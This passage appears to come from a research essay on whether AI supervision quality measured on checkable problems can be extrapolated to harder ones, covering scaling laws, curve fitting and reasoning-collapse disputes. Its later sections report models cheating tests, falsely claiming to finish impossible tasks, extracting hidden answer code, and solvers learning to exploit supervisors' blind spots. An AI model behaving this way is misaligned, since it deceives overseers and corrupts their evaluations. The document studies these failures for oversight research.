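Some of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Suppose a model scores 90% before training and 91% after training on either easy or hard data. The SGR is 100%, but Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of only one point. This may explain the results on ARC, where Hase and colleagues found SGRs near 100% and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gains. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained. If easy data works by eliciting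 knowledge a model already has, it should do little when earlier training has already elicited most of that knowledge.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) uses a different baseline. Its *generalisation gap* is the average accuracy at the difficulties used in training minus the average accuracy at higher difficulties. This gap can be large even if training on easy problems improved accuracy equally at every difficulty, because accuracy on harder problems was already lower before training.

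The evidence can therefore show that the kind of training affects transfer and that the same result can look strong or weak depending on the baseline. It doesn't show how much of the conflict comes from the difficulty measure and how much from the amount of training. Giving models ten examples from each of Kordi and colleagues' tenths, and including tests within the same tenth, would help separate the two. Kordi and colleagues left out same-tenth results because the training and test questions would have been identical, so nobody can calculate an SGR from their data.

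### Hard problems with known answers

All of these experiments used hard problems whose answers people could determine. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for problems such as unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels.

The known answers also influenced the training in small ways. Sun and colleagues saved several versions of each solver during reinforcement learning and kept the one that did best on 500 validation problems, which included levels 4 and 5. Hase and colleagues used accuracy on the hard test questions to decide how long the model's reasoning could be. Neither choice trains the model on hard labels, but both would be impossible for problems that humans can't check. The choice of version is more worrying, because some of the differences on hard problems amounted to only two or three answers.

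A more serious objection is that the models may have seen the test questions in pretraining. ARC was released in 2018, and MMLU, MATH and GSM8K by 2021, all before any of the models in these three language-model studies. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorised answers. If Llama-2 had memorised some of the college questions, a few easy examples might only have prompted it to recall the answers, which would produce the same result as transfer.

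Contamination could also hide transfer. If a model has memorised the answer to a question, it gets the question right without further training, so training can't improve its result. Contamination can also distort the difficulty scale, because a question that thousands of models have memorised will look easy in an IRT analysis even if it is hard to work out. Kordi and colleagues think comparing difficulty levels within a data set reduces the problem, but they agree that only questions written after the models' training would eliminate it.

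Program-generated puzzles largely avoid memorised answers. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with few rotations, such as three, could also solve some cubes scrambled with four or five. This is good evidence of transfer without memorisation, but the transfer reached only one or two steps beyond the training level, and the puzzle's solutions are trivial to check. None of these newer experiments repeats the comparisons of Hase or Kordi and colleagues on a leading 2026 model, which would have far more knowledge to elicit than Llama-2 did.

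Even new test questions would differ from problems nobody can check in what the model could have read about how to solve them. Pretraining data contain textbooks, lectures and worked solutions that explain how to solve college physics problems, so easy examples can elicit knowledge the model already has. The model may know the background to a problem nobody has solved, but it can't have read the solution or an explanation of the method that works.

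## How far the comparison with scaling laws holds

Extending a trend past the last measurement has worked well elsewhere in AI. Developers use the results of small language models to forecast how well much larger ones will predict text, by extending curves known as *neural scaling laws*. Even if supervision quality also changes smoothly with difficulty, extending its curve may not deserve the same confidence.

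### How scaling laws earned trust

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the resources that go into training it. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They found that loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training. For compute $C$ and a constant $C_0$, the fitted law is

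$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050}$, or about 0.89, whatever the starting point, so the results form a straight line on a log-log plot. The relation held over a 100-million-fold range of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, but they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into the formula:

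$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training text. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants estimated from more than 400 models.

Researchers came to trust these forecasts because they could train the larger models and check the results, which also exposed mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor. With a thousand times more compute, the model would be about 166 times larger under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained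 Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier advice partly to a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues kept the same for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. They also note that many of the earlier models were very small and that the trend is slightly curved. So a curve that fitted well over many orders of magnitude still led to poor advice about larger models, and it took further training runs to show this.

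OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an even longer extrapolation. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to forecast 112 high-compute ones. The best general formula was off by 0.6% on average, and the Hoffmann formula's error was nearly four times as large. Both errors are small, but ranking the formulas this way required the results of the high-compute runs.

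### Where supervision curves differ

The first difference is how well the quantity on the horizontal axis is known. Developers can count the compute for a training run before it starts, but they can only estimate the difficulty of a problem nobody has solved. Counting also involves some choice, and Kaplan and colleagues got much cleaner trends when they left out the parameters that convert words into numbers. But anyone can repeat that count for a larger model, whereas predicting the quality of supervision on an uncheckable problem also requires a forecast of the problem's difficulty.

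All the models on a loss curve also predict the same text, so only the model changes from one point to the next. On a supervision curve the supervisor stays the same and the problems change, so every point is a score on a different test. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount. A similar regularity could hold between easier and harder problems, but that is one of the assumptions the extrapolation depends on.

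Supervision curves are shorter and less precise than scaling curves. Solving times in the invented data span a factor of 64, less than two orders of magnitude. METR's original tasks span nearly five orders of magnitude, but Zhou and colleagues had only four groups of problems, and the MATH data set has five levels. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on a test set of 660 million tokens, whereas a supervisor might be tested on 500 problems. If it is right on 80% of them, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, more than a third of the drop between neighbouring levels in the invented example.

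Accuracy is also a bounded score. Only 50 points separate perfect verdicts from chance, so a steady fall has to end. Loss has a limit too, which a formula can include as a floor, but the floor is hard to estimate. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports forecasts that worked for models with up to 20 times more compute, and suggests that poor estimates of the floor often explain the failures. A supervisor's accuracy can fall below 50%, which looks like its natural floor, as it did for some supervisors on the hardest reasoning questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

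The last difference is that nobody can check a forecast of supervision quality on problems too hard for humans to check. A developer who doubts a scaling law can test it by paying for a larger training run. Spending more, on expert time for example, can sometimes let humans check harder problems, but forecasts about the problems they still can't check remain untestable.

There is still a good case for the analogy. Scaling laws were useful before anyone had a settled theory of why they hold, so a curve for supervision could be useful without one too. Averages can also be regular when single cases are not. OpenAI noted that a larger model may do worse on a particular programming problem, but found an approximate power law for the average over many problems. Curves can also be fitted to bounded scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and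 colleagues, 2026) used S-shaped curves that level off to estimate the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of compute. One could also measure the probability a supervisor gives to the correct verdict instead of the share of correct verdicts. This would be a kind of loss and might change more smoothly.

These are good reasons to look for a regular curve among checkable problems, but weaker reasons to extend it far, even for loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental conditions.

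### Loss is easier to forecast than task performance

Supervision quality is performance on a particular task, and such performance is harder to forecast than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether the score on each followed a simple function of the model's loss. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

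Small changes in the experiment could change the kind of trend that appears. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while a study with a wider range did find one. Similarly, a supervision curve that looks flat across four neighbouring difficulty levels might be part of a long decline.

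Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they think better methods may make task performance more predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes several attempts at this, including more flexible formulas and forecasts that use the probability of the correct answer, but concludes that reliable prediction remains difficult.

One cause is the multiple-choice format, in which a model's answer depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong options as the reason such scores are hard to predict. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if three wrong options have 20% each, but wrongly if one of them has 50%. A supervisor choosing between "correct" and "incorrect"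 has only one wrong option, which removes this complication, but a supervisor grading on a five-point scale has four.

OpenAI's programming forecasts come closest to addressing the problem of difficulty. Before GPT-4's training was complete, OpenAI sorted problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then forecast GPT-4's results for each group from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because a very low success rate is difficult or impossible to estimate, so the forecasts only tested extrapolation to much more compute at a given difficulty.

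### Two curves through the same points

Even with a perfect difficulty axis, several curves can fit the same results. In the invented data, let each quadrupling of solving time count as one level, so that one-minute problems are at level 1 and 64-minute problems at level 4. The straight line falls by five points per level. Another reasonable curve falls towards the 50% expected from guessing, and loses the same fraction of its remaining advantage at each level:

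$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.874^{\,\text{level} - 1}.$$

| Level | Time a skilled person needs | Straight line | Decay towards chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 95% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 90% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 16 minutes | 85% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 80% | 80.0% |
| 6 | About two working days | 70% | 72.9% |
| 8 | About seven working weeks | 60% | 67.5% |
| 12 | About 35 working years | 40% | 60.2% |

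The curves stay within 0.7 points of each other over the four measured levels, but they differ by more than seven points at level 8 and by 20 at level 12. A developer who wanted at least 65% of verdicts to be correct would stop at level 7 if they used the straight line and at level 9 if they used the other curve. Problems at level 9 take 16 times longer than those at level 7.

Testing more problems at the same levels is an inefficient way to choose between the curves. With 1,000 checked problems at level 2, the standard error is about 0.95 points, which is larger than the gap between the curves. It would take about 8,000 problems for the gap to equal two standard errors. In practice, even more would be needed, because researchers would normally adjust the line's height and slope to fit the data, which brings it within 0.35 points of the decay curve at all four levels.

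A wider range of difficulty would help much more. About 1,000 checked problems at level 6, where these two curves differ by nearly three points, would be enough to tell them apart. But level 6 is the target in the example, and nobody can check problems that hard.

### Curves with breaks

Both of those curves continue in the same way for ever. A *break* is a change in the level, slope or form of a trend that the earlier points did not show. To describe trends with breaks, Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that joins several power laws smoothly:

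$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

The quantity $x$ is the scale, such as compute, and $a$ is the value $y$ eventually approaches. The curve has $n$ breaks and so $n+1$ segments. Break $i$ is at $d_i$, the slope changes there by $c_i$, and a smaller $f_i$ makes the change sharper. Well before a break, its bracket is close to 1, so it has almost no effect.

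This explains why early data may contain no warning. With a single break, $c_1 = 1$, $f_1 = 0.25$ and $a = 0$, $y$ is 0.0025% lower at a tenth of the distance to the break than it would be without one, and 90% lower at ten times the distance. A gentler break, with $f_1 = 1$, already lowers $y$ by 9% at the early point, so precise measurements might reveal it early enough.

The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that the formula also extrapolates accurately and usually needs few breaks. That is plausible when the data include the start of a change. But *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats such extrapolations as inherently uncertain, and no version of the formula can locate a sharp break far beyond the last measurement. The formula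 is therefore more useful for showing how much a supervision curve could change than for predicting its future values.

### A constant failure rate

A reason to expect a particular curve would reduce the number of candidates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered one for METR's results on how often AI models complete tasks of different lengths. Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human working time. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

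$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's half-life. A model with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

The formula also implies that the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close given the noise in the data. Ord judged that the curve fitted about as well as METR's S-shaped one, with one parameter per model instead of two, but he compared them by eye and asked for a formal test.

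The formula describes solvers. A similar one for a supervisor would assume that its verdicts start out perfect, that it has a constant chance per minute of losing track, and that it guesses from then on. This version does not fit the invented data. To match the 80% at 64 minutes, the half-life must be about 87 minutes, which implies 94% at 16 minutes instead of the 85% in the data. An advantage of a formula with a clear reason behind it is that checkable problems can refute it.

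Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, after seeing METR's data refitted with a *Weibull curve*, which has a second parameter for whether that rate rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that it falls. He also reported that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's S-shaped curve, but that the tasks a model completes 99% of the time are 20 times shorter according to the Weibull curve. Both are standard curves fitted to real data on the same axis, yet the gap between them is larger than in the invented example. In the middle of the range, the choice of curve may not matter much. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems and found similar rankings of the models.

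A model's failure rate can seem to fall with task length across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. It completes 58% of 20-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 34% of 40-minute tasks, but it completes 45% because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half.

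Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a stronger result. If the S-shaped curve is not too steep, even a perfectly precise measurement of it can't show whether failure rates fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and evidence against a falling rate for five leading models in the older data. The reanalysis relies on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify, and its results for METR's newer tasks also depend on how METR obtained the human times.

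If the same is true of supervision, researchers can't use the shape of a supervisor's accuracy curve to work out why the supervisor fails. They would need other evidence, such as repeated verdicts on the same solution or tests that lengthen a solution without changing anything else.

### A line between two plateaus

Engels and colleagues fitted curves to oversight itself. Each of their games has a model that oversees and a model that tries to defeat the oversight, and they rate skill in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. They propose that a model's skill $E$ in a role depends on its general capability $g$ as follows:

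$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha (g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the model is too weak to play the game properly. Above $g_2$ it plays as well as the game allows, so more capability doesn't help. In between, skill rises linearly with capability.

In the debate game, two models argue for different answers to a question and a third model judges who is right. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more capable models judged better but debated about equally well. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On BoolQ, both judging and debating skill stayed mostly flat as models became more capable. A curve fitted to the judges' results on TruthfulQA would therefore have overestimated their improvement on BoolQ.

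Engels and colleagues put general capability on the horizontal axis, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. Their curve can help estimate how a stronger judge would do on similar questions, but not how a given judge would do on harder ones. Someone could try the same shape with difficulty on the horizontal axis instead. It would have a high plateau for easy problems, then a falling line, then a low plateau near chance.

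The data would then have to include part of the low plateau to show where it begins. Engels and colleagues faced a similar problem because some of their data might not reach a plateau, so they chose between the full curve and simpler ones using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This is sensible for describing the data, but it can select a straight line just because the measurements stop too early.

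### A well-measured trend that changed slope

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is probably the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It tracks solvers' performance over time, so it isn't a supervision curve, but it shows what can happen when researchers measure a trend repeatedly. When METR first published it in March 2025, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR compared doubling times for different periods and for two versions of its tasks.

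| Period | Doubling time, 170 older tasks | Doubling time, 228 newer tasks | Growth in one year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The newer series reuses the older estimates for models from before 2023. A time horizon of one hour would grow to under four hours in a year at the long-run rate, and to more than 17 hours at the rate since 2024.

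Some of the change comes from the measurements. Changing the tasks and re-estimating fewer models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. But the doubling time also shortened on the older tasks alone, so the new tasks can't be the whole explanation. The time scale may contribute too. Nguyen and Fithian argue that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, and leading models passed through the easier stretch after 2023.

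At least one careful forecaster underestimated the change. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, which the forecaster raised to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The predecessor's was roughly five hours, so on a logarithmic scale this single release covered more than half the distance to the year-end forecast. The forecaster doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR has so few reliably timed long tasks.

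The newest figures don't show whether the slope has changed again. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary from October 2026, reports that METR's current fit gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). That is almost the same as in January, but the summary also lists several newer models for which METR has published no time horizon. METR already had relatively few tasks in January that the latest models couldn't complete, and without harder ones it will be difficult to tell whether the trend has continued.

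## What could change beyond the last checked level

METR's trend became steeper while researchers could still measure it, but such a change would go unnoticed on problems nobody can check. A trend can break because of how answers are scored, when a supervisor or solver gets worse gradually but the chosen measure shows a sudden drop. It can also break because the underlying process changes, for example when a supervisor stops following an argument and starts judging how convincing it looks. Scoring the same answers on a finer scale can remove the first kind of break, but not the second.

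### Sudden drops from gradual change

The best-known argument about this distinction was about larger models rather than harder problems. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed many tasks on which performance stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

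Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns no credit unless all ten are right. If better models raise the accuracy of a single step from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 99%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Accuracy on each step improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores improved much more smoothly with model size.

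Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that exact matching could hide gradual progress, so the disagreement was mostly about how much this explained. It probably doesn't explain everything, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores.

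An all-or-nothing score can be the right one, since a proof with one false step in twenty fails to prove its conclusion. Partial credit is still useful because it can show a decline before the all-or-nothing score starts to fall.

The same arithmetic applies when problems get harder. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies a constant failure rate, like the one Ord proposed for METR's tasks, to the steps of a puzzle. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and a puzzle of size $N$ takes $L(N)$ steps, then

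$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{L(N)}.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes $2^N - 1$ moves. In Checkers Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers swap places along a line with one empty space, which takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The table shows how a 1% error rate per move would affect each puzzle.

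| Size $N$ | Hanoi: moves | Hanoi: success | Checkers: moves | Checkers: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 24 | 79% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 48 | 62% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 80 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 120 | 30% |

The solver is equally reliable on both puzzles, but its success rate collapses on one and declines gently on the other. The collapse occurs because only a perfect solution counts as success and difficulty is measured by the number of disks, while each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Both sets of results lie on one smooth curve when plotted against the number of moves.

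Supervisors can produce such a collapse too. Suppose a supervisor reads a proof line by line, wrongly objects to 1% of the correct lines, and rejects the proof at the first objection. It will accept 61% of correct proofs with 50 lines but only 13% of those with 200 lines, even though it judges individual lines equally well in both.

### The dispute over puzzles

The clearest dispute about a break along a difficulty axis began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Besides the two puzzles above, they used Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent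 is there too. A simulator checked every move.

As the puzzles got larger, the models' accuracy declined gradually and then dropped to nearly zero, at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room for more. When the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, they still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

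In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead. Some models cut their answers short, writing that they would leave out the remaining moves to save space. The models also failed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which had no solution because the boat held only three people. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

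Lawsen's point about output limits doesn't explain the main result, because by Lawsen's calculation the limit shouldn't matter until 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early because they wrongly estimated how much output space they had. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, which is hard to explain by a lack of space.

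Two papers tested the output explanation directly. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still ran into trouble at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025) let a model make each move through an interface and see the result before making the next, but this didn't delay the collapse either.

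In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Someone who measured difficulty by the number of pairs and saw the model struggle at five would have forecast failure at 100. Forecasts based on a poor difficulty scale can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

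### Small errors and hard steps

Models do fail on the Tower of Hanoi, but this needn't mean that their reasoning breaks down at a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks randomly so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew, even though the models only had to follow the rule.

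Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small errors in how a model attends to earlier text, which add up until they change an answer. A constant, independent error rate fitted their data badly, because the errors are correlated. Their own formula has one parameter, $r$, for the amount of noise and another for the number of ways to go wrong. If the second parameter is 2, the formula becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}.$$

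With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is practically 100% at 25 moves and 98% at 50, then 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Someone who measured only up to 50 moves would see an almost flat line and might extend it. Accuracy drops sharply after that even though the model makes errors in the same way throughout.

The formula fitted well in most of the eight tasks Raju and Netrapalli tried, from reversing lists to multiplication, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. They suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed method, the formula fitted again, which supports their explanation. If they are right, the process itself changes with the length of the numbers, and a user who saw only the final sums would have no direct way of knowing that the model had switched methods.

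A few unusually hard steps can also cause breaks. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave the model the strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time, showing it only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. On Checkers Jumping, error rates were near zero for most moves but above 50% for a few moves on the larger boards. Voting among repeated answers removes random errors, but it can't fix a step the model usually gets wrong.

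A good result at one problem size doesn't guarantee a good result at the next size up. In the most unusual case, GPT-5.2 with voting solved Checkers Jumping in every run with 14 checkers of each colour, in none with 15, and in 96% with 16, although the strategy and rules were the same at all three sizes. When Pushkin and Abbé also had the model look several moves ahead before choosing one, it solved all three sizes every time. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so which steps are hard seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle.

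Two studies from April 2026 used newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond some size. They argue that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually, so an abrupt drop indicates that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

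That conclusion is stronger than their results support. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point. They also note that a solver with constant accuracy per move would fail sharply on the Tower of Hanoi, so an abrupt drop could come from either shortcuts or an accumulation of small errors.

The other study, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on some block-stacking problems at sizes where conventional planning programs failed. So performance does not always collapse as problems get larger, even on planning puzzles.

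### How a supervisor can fail near the boundary

These puzzles test solvers, and supervisors can fail in other ways too. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that supervisors often check a solution by solving the problem again. If such a supervisor's own success at solving problems dropped suddenly, as in the Tower of Hanoi column of the table, the share of correct answers it accepts would also drop. A developer would at least notice that the supervisor had begun to reject almost everything.

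A supervisor's failure to follow an argument is harder to notice when it still gives a verdict. It may then rely on fluent writing, familiar methods or a confident tone. Suppose its verdicts are right 95% of the time on arguments it can follow and 60% of the time when it relies on these cues. If it can follow all arguments at one level of difficulty, 80% at the next and 60% at the one after, its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 88% and then 81%. The decline looks steady, and one might expect it to level off at 60%.

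But that 60% depends on correct answers looking better than wrong ones. A solver trained to please the supervisor may learn to make wrong answers look better than correct ones, which would push the figure below 50%. Results from checkable problems would give little warning of this, because most verdicts there still come from real checking.

Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the rest are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. AI agents can also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming\_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers used to checking human work may not think to look for this.

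Training can quickly concentrate a solver's mistakes in the types its supervisor tends to miss. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of calculation errors but only 10% of hidden gaps in an argument, and that 90 of a solver's 100 wrong answers contain calculation errors while the other ten contain gaps. The supervisor rejects 82 of the 100 and accepts nine of each type. If the developer trains the solver on the accepted answers, and its new mistakes have the same mix as the wrong answers that were accepted, half of them are gaps and the supervisor rejects only 50%. After another round with the same supervisor and problems of the same difficulty, 90% of the mistakes are gaps and the supervisor rejects 18%.

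Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured a similar effect with tiny computer programs, whose true quality they could establish by running them. A simple checker learned to predict a program's quality from its operations, without running it. They generated many candidates for each task and kept the one with the highest predicted quality. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the chosen program rose at first, peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.08 with one candidate and 0.10 with 2,048. Choosing among the same 2,048 by running them gave 0.83.

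The decline doesn't always happen. In a larger set of possible programs, true quality levelled off instead of falling, and when language models judged ordinary programming tasks, a stronger judge held up better than a weak one. In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed reward model. Its predicted reward rose while its real performance fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with true results for a 10% sample, the final performance was six times as high. These experiments are small, but they suggest that a steady supply of true results can limit the damage. People can't supply true results for problems beyond those they can check, so a supervisor that held up well during training on checkable problems may have done so only because people kept correcting it.

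### Tasks the solver cannot do

The solver may also behave differently on tasks beyond its ability. Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' figures for impossible programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

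Correct work is usually the easiest way for a solver to earn approval on a task it can do, but on one it can't do, it can earn approval only if the supervisor makes a mistake or the solver deceives it. Near the limit of the solver's ability, wrong answers may therefore shift from ordinary slips to answers that exploit the way the supervisor checks. The share of ordinary slips a supervisor catches is a poor guide to the share of exploitative answers it would catch.

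Beyond the last checked level, people may not know which tasks are impossible. Shojaee and colleagues at first included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in their test, although mathematicians already had a rule for telling which ones can be solved. A set of open mathematical conjectures could easily include false ones, and any "proof" of a false conjecture is wrong, however convincing it looks.

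The way evaluators count cheating can also produce an apparent break. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating attempts.

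| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

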